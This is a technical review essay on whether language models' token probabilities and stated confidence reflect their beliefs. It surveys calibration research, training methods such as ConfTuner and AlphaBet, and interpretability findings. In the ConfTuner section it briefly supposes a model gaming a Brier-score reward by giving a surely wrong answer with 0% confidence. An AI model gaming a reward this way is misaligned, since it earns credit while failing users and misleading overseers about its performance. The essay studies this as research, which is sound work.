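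*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) still cites the gap Hu and Levy found as a reason to use token probabilities rather than ask models for judgements. That choice is sound despite the criticism, because continuation probabilities are the right measure for studying how models produce text. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) rewrote multiple-choice questions about probability as texts to complete. They too found that the two formats gave different results, as we would expect if models choose an answer in one and continue a text in the other.

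### Three cases

Wagner and Abend treat a text as written by an agent with beliefs about the world and desires that determine how it puts those beliefs into words. A prompt can indicate what the agent has seen and what it is trying to do. They consider three cases.

In one case, an outcome can be worded in several ways, so even an agent who is certain of heads would divide the probability between wordings. This is called surface-form competition. It doesn't arise in the other two cases, which assume that each outcome has only one wording.

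In another case, the agent has seen how the coin landed. If such agents always report what they saw, 60% of their reports say "heads", which matches the coin's chance of landing heads. The two rates no longer match if the agents lie, misperceive the coin or leave out outcomes that seem too obvious to mention.

In the remaining case, the agent hasn't seen the coin and has to guess. If $w^x$ is the prompt, $w^y$ is the wording for outcome $y$, and $b$ is the agent's belief, the probability of the answer is

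$$p(w^y \mid w^x) = \sum_{f} p(f \mid w^x)\, p\big(f(b) = y\big).$$

This is equation (2) in the paper. Each $f$ is a rule for turning a belief into an answer, and $p(f \mid w^x)$ is the probability that an agent in the situation described by the prompt would use that rule. Suppose the agent believes that heads has a 60% chance. Given the prompt, there is a 75% chance that the agent always names the more probable side, and a 25% chance that it says "heads" 60% of the time. The probability of "heads" is then $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.90$. Reading this as the agent's belief would overstate it by 30 percentage points, even though the belief is accurate and the wording is unambiguous.

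The probability of an answer will match the probability of the event if the agent's belief is correct and the agent gives each answer in proportion to that belief. Wagner and Abend call these conditions correct belief and faithful reporting. The probabilities can also match by coincidence. If 60% of agents always say "heads" and 40% always say "tails", "heads" has a probability of 0.60 whatever the agents believe, which is correct if the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Wagner and Abend see no reason to expect such coincidences in general. To learn only what a model believes, we don't need its belief to be correct, but we still need faithful reporting. This is the assumption of truthful reporting, with the answer's probability as the report.

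### Why accuracy favours a single answer

Faithful reporting conflicts with accuracy. If heads has a 60% chance and a model answers "heads" with frequency $r$, its expected accuracy is

$$0.6r + 0.4(1-r) = 0.4 + 0.2r.$$

| How often the model says "heads" | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 100% | 60% |

Accuracy keeps rising until the model never says "tails", so answering in proportion to belief is 8 percentage points less accurate than always saying "heads". The gap can be larger when there are more options. If a model has beliefs of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in four answers, it is right 30% of the time when it answers in proportion to those beliefs and 40% of the time when it always gives its best guess. Rewarding a model for accuracy therefore encourages answer frequencies that don't match its beliefs.

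How far training pushes a model in this direction depends on the penalty that developers usually add for moving away from the pretrained distribution. Suppose the pretrained model gave "heads" its correct probability $b$, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + \frac{2b-1}{\beta}.$$

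With $\beta = 0.1$, a belief of 0.55 becomes an answer probability of 0.77, 0.60 becomes 0.92, 0.70 becomes 0.992 and 0.80 becomes 0.999. These probabilities are far more extreme than the beliefs, but a stronger belief still produces a higher probability, so in this idealised case someone who knew $\beta$ could recover the belief from the exact probability. Someone who only sampled 50 answers could hardly tell 0.992 from 0.999. In practice, rewards also cover much more than accuracy, and training may stop well short of the best trade-off.

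Models may not answer in proportion to a probability even when told to. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes experiments in which the prompt asked models to output "1" with a stated probability, and their answers didn't follow the requested rates. When a model gave several answers in one reply, later answers seemed to compensate for earlier ones. In replies with ten answers, the number of "1"s varied too little from reply to reply in all five models. Because the prompt stated the probability, the models didn't need to form a correct belief about it, but they still failed to match their answer frequencies to it.

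### What people write and what is true

A model that does not aim at accuracy can still inherit a bias from what people choose to mention, as in the green banana example that Wagner and Abend cite. To illustrate how strong this reporting bias can be, suppose 900 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 100 are green, and writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. The texts then contain 9 mentions of yellow bananas and 30 of green ones. A model that matches the texts perfectly gives yellow a probability of 0.23, although the true share is 0.90. More text of the same kind would not help. Correcting the bias would require knowing how often writers mention each colour, and for most subjects nobody has measured that.

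Word associations can also affect a model's probabilities more than whether an event is possible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compares the probabilities models give to unlikely but possible events and to impossible ones. When neither event's wording was closely related to its context, six models from the Yi and SmolLM families gave the possible event the higher probability in 68% to 77% of pairs. When only the impossible event had related wording, they favoured the possible one in 23% to 36% of pairs, well below chance.

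The opinions in a text can be wrong as well as unrepresentative. Wagner and Abend imagine a model whose answers about the shape of the Earth follow a 2022 survey of American adults. It answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time, and "not sure" 10% of the time. These frequencies might describe the population well, but a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% chance. Each user would also see only one sampled answer, so about one in ten would read that the Earth is flat, with no sign that people disagree. Wagner and Abend would prefer every user to get an answer that describes the split in opinion.

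The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the probability that it is right. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, though only about 60% of them choose the correct answer. Some researchers train or test models against the share of human annotators who chose each label and treat that share as the probability that the label is correct. Wagner and Abend object that the relationship between the share and the probability depends on the subject and on whether people's errors are independent.

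### Overconfidence as a category error

Wagner and Abend use their framework to reinterpret published results. One of their main examples is Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who tested whether models hedge when they are unsure. They compared two numbers for each answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim, judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. For an answer with one claim, the faithfulness score is

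$$1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

A judge model compared the meanings of the answers, so "1961" and "I think he was born in 1961" counted as agreeing. The measure therefore doesn't depend on the probability of one exact string, but it equates the model's confidence with the consistency of its answers.

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered decisively even when their further answers to the same question disagreed. The summary score weighted all levels of confidence equally, so a model that never hedged would get about 0.5, and these models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When prompts asked them to hedge when uncertain, one result reached 0.70 and another 0.63, but the rest stayed below 0.60. Yona and colleagues concluded that models are poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

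Wagner and Abend argue that this conclusion rests on a "category error", because the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to match the probability that the answer is correct. For example, suppose two hypothetical models are both 60% sure that someone was born in 1961. Model A always answers 1961 and adds that it is about 60% sure. Its decisiveness is 0.6 and its confidence is 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6, and its caveat counts as "unnecessary hedging" under the definition. Model B answers 1961 60% of the time and gives other years the rest of the time, and it never hedges. When it answers 1961, its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so its faithfulness is also 0.6. The two models get the same score, although only model A has stated its belief exactly.

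The example supports the criticism, but Yona and colleagues mostly found behaviour like that of model B. If flat statements express near certainty, a model that flatly states one birth year and then, asked again, flatly states another can't be expressing one coherent belief. This conclusion doesn't treat answer frequencies as degrees of belief. Someone could defend the models by saying that a short answer is only a guess. That defence is plausible for the ordinary prompt, which asked for a succinct answer, but weaker for the prompts that asked the models to hedge when unsure. The category-error objection is therefore stronger when Yona and colleagues fault models for "unnecessary hedging" than when they fault them for missing hedges.

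Wagner and Abend extend the argument to the overconfidence of post-trained models in general. They count it as evidence for their framework, since a model that aims to give its best answer should concentrate its probability on that answer. But overconfident beliefs would produce the same pattern. A model that is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, and samples in proportion to its confidence, would give those answers as often as a model that is 60% sure of them but gives its best guess 90% of the time. Post-trained models also don't always err in the direction the framework predicts. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, those that reasoned before answering were underconfident on grade-school mathematics.

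They also criticise Kalai and Vempala, who proved that calibrated models must sometimes make up facts, for assuming that calibration is appropriate when a model generates answers. The theorem still holds, because it states what follows if a model is calibrated. But the criticism affects how much the theorem matters for a chat assistant, which need not be calibrated in this sense.

### A defence of consistency

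*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), which shares two authors with the hedging study, defends that study's measure, though not in a direct reply. It still defines a model's "intrinsic uncertainty" by how likely the model is to give conflicting answers. It also gives hedges a meaning that a user could check. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not the answer is correct. Under that definition, the hedge describes consistency, so judging it by consistency is not a category error.

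This defence changes what the user learns, because a contestant who is 60% sure but always gives the same answer would have to say "I am confident", which most listeners would misunderstand. The benefits that Yona and colleagues claim also require consistency to be calibrated against the truth. In their example, a model has 60% confidence in a group of answers, of which 60% are correct, so it can give them all with a suitable hedge instead of withholding them. Always giving the best guess would destroy this calibration.

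Yona and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that post-training tends to make models favour their most probable answers and become overconfident, and that base models often give the best picture of what a model knows. They regard the loss of this information as damage to repair and call for training methods that preserve it, while Wagner and Abend regard the loss as what we should expect from a model trained to give good answers. The 2024 study also notes that its framework could measure confidence from a model's internal representations instead of from repeated answers, which offers a way to meet the objection.

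### When training on answers produces a spread

In an earlier version of their paper, *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025), Wagner and Abend point out that ordinary training on text will produce a single best guess, as rewards can, if the text itself consists of predictions. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average log loss, which leads the model's probabilities to match the spread of answers in the training data, given the information the model can use.

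The spread depends on how much the writers knew. Suppose the model knows only that the coin has a 60% chance of heads. Every writer chooses the most probable answer given what they know, and some have a clue that points to the correct side with a fixed probability.

| What the writers know | How often they write "heads" |
|---|---|
| They saw the coin | 60% |
| The odds, and a clue that is right 90% of the time | 58% |
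| The odds, and a clue that is right 55% of the time | 100% |
| Only the odds | 100% |

Writers with the 90% clue follow it whether it points to heads or tails, so they write "heads" $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$ of the time. The 55% clue is too weak to outweigh the odds favoring heads, so writers with that clue write "heads" even when it points to tails. Training on the first two kinds of text produces a probability close to the chance of the event, while training on the last two produces near certainty, although the loss function is the same and no developer rewarded accuracy.

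Training with cross-entropy therefore produces a useful spread of probabilities when the writers know much more than the model, but a single guess when they are guessing from the same evidence as the model. People don't always guess like the writers in the table. Wagner and Abend note that people often randomize their predictions, sometimes choosing the less likely side. If they chose each side in proportion to its chance, a model trained even on text made up entirely of guesses would give "heads" a probability of 0.60.

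The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning. If the example answers come from people who looked up the facts, a model that can't tell which answer is right should still spread its probability over the possible answers. If they come from a model that always gives its best guess, the trained model will learn to do the same. This may help explain why a version of Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than one that also had preference training.

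### Does the objection reach base models?

Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, tested whether training with cross-entropy recovers a known distribution. They trained small models of about 6 million parameters from scratch on the names of numbers from "zero" to "two million". They drew the numbers from distributions they chose, so they knew the right probability of every string. The models closely reproduced uniform, linear and binomial distributions. They also learned a pattern that repeated every ten numbers, in which a number's position can often be told from its last word.

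The models failed when a number's probability depended on whether it was divisible by 3, which its last word doesn't reveal. They settled on an approximation that missed this pattern. They also gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which often appear inside longer numbers. Cross-entropy produced a spread of probabilities rather than a single best guess, but the spread could be wrong when the probability depended on what the string meant.

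The calibrated base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments are harder to explain with Wagner and Abend's framework. The framework treats a question that follows several example questions and answers as a request for a prediction, for which the ideal model puts all its probability on the best answer. Every prompt in the experiments included five such examples, yet the base models spread their probability across answers roughly in line with their accuracy. A question format alone therefore doesn't make a base model concentrate its probability on its best guess.

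As the table of writers suggests, people who write answers to trivia or mathematics questions usually know them or have looked them up, so a base model that is unsure what they would write should spread its probability across several answers.

Base models are also poorly calibrated on some questions whose answers the prompt doesn't settle. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) compares base and instruction-tuned models on uncertain outcomes, using multiple-choice prompts. Both kinds were poorly calibrated, but the instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1, as Wagner and Abend would predict, while the base models stayed close to 0.5. On average, Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 as a base model and overconfident by 0.22 after instruction tuning. The base models' probabilities failed to match the outcomes even though these models were not choosing a best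 guess.

The accuracy argument thus applies mainly to post-trained models, while reporting bias and common errors affect base models too. Switching to a base model to avoid the accuracy problem may also shift more of the probability to text that doesn't answer the question. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that fix the odds between a few options. The instruction-tuned models generally put more of their total probability on those options.

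### The case for using the probabilities anyway

Wagner and Abend discuss the opposing view in only one short paragraph, where they divide it into two positions. One is that a model trained to match text can estimate the chances of events, perhaps after a simple transformation. The strongest support for this position comes from base models answering factual questions, where writers are well informed and so what they write is a good guide to what is true. The position can be useful for trivia even if it doesn't hold for banana colours.

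The other position is that the probabilities remain useful even when a model has to give its best answer. In practice, how much a model's answers vary helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, which would be impossible if the model followed the accuracy argument perfectly and always gave the same answer to a question. Yona and colleagues report that semantic entropy, a measure of how much answers vary in meaning, ranked correct answers as more certain than incorrect ones 79% of the time on average across 30 combinations of model and task, where chance would be 50%. However, a ranking doesn't give the probability that an answer is correct. In their simulation with a somewhat weaker score of 71%, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

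Answer probabilities can help to estimate the truth even if they were never supposed to match it. Scientists can calibrate the widths of tree rings against rainfall records and use them to estimate the weather of earlier years, even though trees don't grow in order to record rainfall. Dixon's correction uses a language model's answer probabilities in the same way, so it doesn't require the model to have correct beliefs or to report them faithfully. Dixon also treats the complete prompt, including the instructions, as part of the measurement, which allows for Wagner and Abend's point that a prompt can change what the model is trying to do.

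## Are probabilities the model states more truthful than its token probabilities?

A language model that gives the same answer every time can still say it is about 60% sure, if the prompt asks for both an answer and the probability that it is right. This is part of Wagner and Abend's case for having models express their doubts in words. The stated probability is about the claim, however the model words its answer.

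Stated probabilities can therefore avoid both surface-form competition and the pull towards a best guess. But the model still samples the stated number from a distribution over possible numbers. If it gives "60" a probability of 0.5, "70" 0.3 and "90" 0.2, about a fifth of users will read "90%". Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the numbers people write. Post-training may reward it for sounding sure, if the people or models scoring its answers prefer confident ones. Neither compares the number with what the model believes.

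The probabilities a model states also cluster around a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values across the whole dataset, and more than half the time it wrote exactly 95%.

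### The better measure depends on the prompt

Early comparisons disagreed. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling answers, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that which method does better can depend on how researchers take the measurements.

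Kim and Kang tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 settings. They prompted each model to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts, including the bare question and the original prompt. The token score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

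| Score for the same answers | Average calibration error | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score in the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probability ranks answers better than the token score after the bare question but worse than the token score in the original prompt. Changing the prompt changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 settings for ranking and in 8 for calibration, counting only statistically clear reversals. It also shifted the difference in calibration error between the two measures by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of that difference after the bare question (0.304).

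The two token scores have nearly the same average calibration error, but one is usually too low and the other too high. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149, below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 settings. In the original prompt it was 0.732, above accuracy in all 20. Most of the change in ranking came from telling the model to reply with only a short guess, even without asking for a probability. A chat model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a name on its own probably gets a low probability however sure the model is. If so, the token score after the bare question is low because the semantic proxy fails, and it is weak evidence about whether the model reports its beliefs truthfully.

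Stated probabilities also vary with the wording of an answer. Kim and Kang put ready-made answers into the prompt and had the models write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the dataset's preferred spelling received a probability 0.114 higher than another accepted one. The correct answer received only 0.056 more on average than a wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it received less. The models did give low probabilities to grossly wrong answers, with those taken from unrelated questions averaging only 0.183.

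Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated and token confidence in five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions to avoid the effect of wording. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probability of the letter they chose. On easier tests, neither measure was consistently better calibrated.

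The MMLU-Pro result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stated numbers correct for the pull towards a best guess. If training had made these models exaggerate their best guesses, the letter's probability would already be higher than the belief, and the stated number, which is higher still, would be even further from it. The stated number could be truthful only if the models were very sure of answers they gave a much lower probability when choosing. That is possible, but it would mean their beliefs were badly wrong.

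### How a model arrives at the number

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked inside models to find out where stated confidence comes from. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and then chose one of ten labels for its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The model's stated confidence does not seem to be simply a readout of its token probabilities, because they predict it poorly. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in confidence stated in the same run, and 8.4% when the researchers showed the model its answer again in a separate run. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including the lowest and the highest, together explained 10%. The model's activations (the internal values that its layers compute) at the line break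 straight after the answer explained a further 38%.

The low percentages are less surprising because the labels were not very stable. The model's confidence in the first run explained only about 40% of the variance in its confidence in the second.

Activations can explain variance in the label without causing it, so Kumaran and colleagues also altered the activations. They computed the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The same change one token later had no effect. In another test, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which the model had been unsure. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed.

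Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing, stores the result and retrieves it when the prompt asks for a rating. Changes at the line break had their largest effect in layers 21 to 26 of the network's 62, while changes at the colon just before the confidence label took effect later, after about layer 30. Preventing the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. In a shorter prompt, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a request for confidence that comes afterwards.

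They also altered the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, and found no effect on the stated confidence. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that chose the answer. This is good evidence that the stated number depends on an internal assessment. But that assessment isn't necessarily more accurate than the token probabilities. The average log-probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the stated confidence.

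The log-probabilities also describe one exact wording of the answer. Their weak relation to stated confidence may therefore come partly from using the probability of one wording as a proxy for the probability of its meaning. Comparing stated confidence with the total probability of all wordings that share that meaning would show how much. The researchers also did not test instructions such as "respond confidently", which they list as future work. If such an instruction raised the stated number without changing the assessment at the line break, it would show that the model's stated confidence can differ from its assessment.

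### Training a model to state the right number

Developers can also train the stated number directly. In *ConfTuner* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues do so with a version of the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule that penalises the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The model first answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is usually 100. Let $q_i$ be the probability it gives to writing the number $i$, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The tokenised Brier score is

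$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

This is the average penalty the model would receive if it sampled its number many times. To see which distribution over numbers does best, let $\eta$ be the true chance that the answer is right. Averaging over right and wrong outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(q,Y)]=\eta(1-\eta)+\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(\frac{i}{N}-\eta\right)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the number the model writes. The second is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $\eta$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, always writing 60 gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Writing 50 half the time and 70 the other half gives 0.25, even though those numbers average 60.

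Like a reward for accuracy, this score pushes the model to concentrate its probability on a single output. If the model does this with its answers, their frequencies no longer match its beliefs, but doing it with stated probabilities causes no such harm, because the best single output is the right number.

Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, and tested them on it and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen's error on HotpotQA was still 0.421 after training, so a training objective with the right optimum doesn't ensure that training will reach it.

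The guarantee also assumes the answer is fixed. If reinforcement learning rewarded only a good Brier score, a model could earn the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward therefore has to depend on accuracy too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study training for accuracy and calibration together in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. One function sets the reward for the stated confidence when the answer is right, and another sets it when the answer is wrong.

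### Missing evidence and misreported evidence

A forecast can be poor because the forecaster lacked information or because the stated number doesn't fit the information they had. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes mathematically. Its system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and state probabilities for events such as policy decisions. The model forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known, using only articles available by each date.

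Let $q$ be the probability supported by everything in the archive on a given date, $q^H$ the probability supported by what the model has found, and $p$ the probability it states. Let $D(a,b)$ be the expected score lost by stating $b$ when $a$ is correct. The average loss compared with an ideal forecaster who uses the whole archive is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(q,q^H)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D(q^H,p)\big].$$

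Ye and colleagues call the first term the information gap and the second the reporting gap. Suppose the same few articles appear before two equally common kinds of event. The full archive would support a probability of 0.80 for one kind and 0.50 for the other, so the articles alone support the average, 0.65. If the model states 0.75, the information gap is the average squared difference between 0.65 and the probabilities the archive supports, $0.15^2=0.0225$. The reporting gap is the squared difference between 0.75 and 0.65, $0.10^2=0.01$.

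The model can report its belief truthfully and still have a reporting gap. If it misreads the articles, comes to believe the probability is 0.75 and says so, the reporting gap is still 0.01.

Even with a proper score, details of the training algorithm can change which number it favours. AlphaBet uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several forecasts for the same question and rewards each according to how its score compares with the group's average. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the evidence supports 0.60 for "yes", and the forecasts in the group vary slightly around 0.60. Brier scores then vary less when the outcome is "yes" than when it is "no", in a ratio of about 0.4 to 0.6. Dividing by the spread gives extra weight to "yes" outcomes, and training pulls the forecasts towards

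$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.6/0.4+0.4/0.6}\approx 0.69.$$

The imbalance and the pull both grow as the forecasts rise. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also run in the opposite direction. Ye and colleagues therefore leave out the division. In their experiments, including it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the most probable outcome was right.

AlphaBet reduced the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one forecasting benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. On the first, the untrained model did only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, which would have scored 0.771. Tests that varied the evidence and the forecaster separately showed that the model got better at both searching and stating probabilities.

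### When one answer gets several numbers

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of training ties confidence to a particular text rather than to its meaning. They examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained with reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. The model stated different confidence values when it gave the same answer in different words. Even when the answer was held fixed, it gave substantial probability to several confidence values. Yu and colleagues conclude that such training calibrates how the model reports confidence rather than its uncertainty about meanings.

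Some of this variation may be legitimate, because two responses can reach the same answer by different reasoning, and a model might reasonably be surer after a better argument. Kim and Kang's test with alternative spellings is easier to interpret, because the question and prompt stayed the same and only the answer's spelling changed. A truthful report about a claim shouldn't rise by 0.114 because the answer is spelled differently.

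Yu and colleagues propose leaving out the stated number. Their method samples several answers to each question during training. Let $Q$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\hat p$ be the share of the other samples with the same meaning. On top of the usual reward for accuracy, each answer earns

$$Q\hat p+(1-Q)(1-\hat p).$$

Training rewards correct answers more when they agree with the other samples, and incorrect ones more when they disagree. After training, the researchers calculate confidence from semantic entropy as $e^{-H_{\text{sem}}}$. Confidence is 1 when all the answers agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two meanings.

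The table shows average calibration errors on four question-answering datasets. Rewarding Doubt and RLCR are earlier methods that train stated confidence.

| Model | Untrained, from semantic entropy | Rewarding Doubt, stated | RLCR, stated | Semantic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.122 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.184 | 0.130 |

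The semantic reward had the lowest error for all three models, but its error was only slightly lower than Rewarding Doubt's for Qwen and Mistral. It may also make answers less truthful as reports of belief. If a model is sure of a false answer, training with this reward makes it vary its answers. This gives readers a better warning that the answer is wrong, but it also suggests a doubt the model may not have.

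### Averaging over the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues combine stated and token confidence. When a model writes "95%", it has also given some probability to other digits. Their method uses those probabilities to calculate an average:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_1=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_2=d),$$

where $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit. Suppose the tens digit has a probability of 0.7 of being 9, 0.2 of being 8 and 0.1 of being 7, and the units digit has 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The average is $86+4=90$, although the model wrote 95. The calculation treats the two digits as independent. That is only an approximation, because a model that had written 8 first might have continued differently. Calculating the exact average would require running the model again for every possible first digit.

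With Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets, the method produced at least 630 different confidence values per dataset, compared with at most 12 for the stated numbers. This makes it easier to choose a cut-off. On the film reviews, a user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to discard 39.7% of the answers with the stated numbers and 28.1% with the averages. The chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one was 0.661 with the stated numbers, 0.670 with the averages and 0.623 with the probability of the class label alone. Calibration error was almost the same, at 0.235 with the stated numbers and 0.234 with the averages.

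So the digit probabilities contain some information that the written number leaves out, but averaging over them does little to reduce overconfidence. Averaging also assumes that the spread over possible numbers reflects the model's uncertainty. If a model gives "60" and "90" equal probability, the average is 75, a number the model would never write. Training with the tokenised Brier score would remove this spread, and averaging would then add almost nothing.

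### Access to token probabilities

Digit averaging works only where a service returns token probabilities, and whether it does seems to depend on the model and interface. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the interfaces that don't return them, but Dixon's experiments used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o mini. Users therefore have to check the version they are using. Where a service returns only text, they can ask the model for a number or sample repeated answers.

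For reasoning models, token probabilities may be of little use even when they are available. Suppose a model reasons in writing about a covered coin and concludes "heads" in 60% of attempts and "tails" in the other 40%. By the time it writes the final answer, it has already reached a conclusion, so the answer's token may have a probability of 0.99 whichever side it names. Estimating the 60% would take many complete attempts. The model can state a probability after reasoning in a single attempt, and that number can take the reasoning into account. Kumaran and colleagues found that in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, information about the stated confidence built up over the written reasoning and peaked at the last token of that reasoning.

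This is a practical reason to use token probabilities for models that answer directly and stated probabilities for models that reason first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses both to test whether models update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But if researchers measure one group of models by token probabilities and another by stated probabilities, a difference between the groups may come from the measurement method. To rule this out, they could measure at least some of the models both ways.

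## Is there a latent belief for the report to match?

Suppose a model's written answer gives a 70% chance that a covered coin landed heads, but the model answers "heads" in 80% of samples. At most one of these numbers can equal its belief, and neither can if it has no belief. So whether truthful reporting is worth testing depends on what counts as a model's belief.

One view, the output reading, is that a model's belief is a function of its output probabilities. If its belief in heads is the 0.80 it outputs, a report of 0.80 is truthful by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Another view, the separate-state reading, is that a belief is distinct from the report, and is either a state inside the network or a disposition that shows in many kinds of behaviour. A report of 0.80 may then fail to match the belief, so calling it truthful makes a claim about the model that could be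 false.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to a model. They consider it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they think present techniques may well fail to reveal them even if they exist.

They argue that these attributions should be interpreted literally because researchers support them with measurements, and because the credences are in claims about the world, such as who directed a film. A shorthand for next-token probabilities would cover only claims about which token comes next. Many researchers also say they want honest models, which suggests they care about belief and not only about useful, calibrated numbers. Some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning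 presupposes the separate-state reading, because if belief were the same as output, the imitator would have nothing to misreport.

### Credence as the probability of "yes"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the most explicit version of the output reading. To find a model's credence in a claim $p$, they ask "Is it the case that $p$?" and look at the probability of the replies. In the simplest version, which they call the Yes-No approximation, the credence is

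$$cr(p) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

The full definition replaces "yes" with every reply that assents to the claim and "no" with every reply that dissents. Here is an invented distribution for the covered coin:

| Reply to "Is it the case that the coin landed heads?" | Type | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Assent | 0.42 |
| "Yeah", "It did" and similar | Assent | 0.14 |
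| "No" | Dissent | 0.18 |
| "It didn't" and similar | Dissent | 0.02 |
| "Probably" | Neither | 0.04 |
| "As an AI, I can't know that" | Neither | 0.20 |

The probability of "yes" alone is 0.42, which would suggest that the model leans towards tails. Adding the other ways of assenting gives 0.56. Hofweber and colleagues consider this still too low, because some probability goes to evasive replies that have nothing to do with how strongly the model believes the claim. They therefore divide by the total probability of assent and dissent, which gives $0.56/0.76$, or 0.74. The Yes-No approximation gives $0.42/0.60$, or 0.70. How close the two are in real models is an empirical question.

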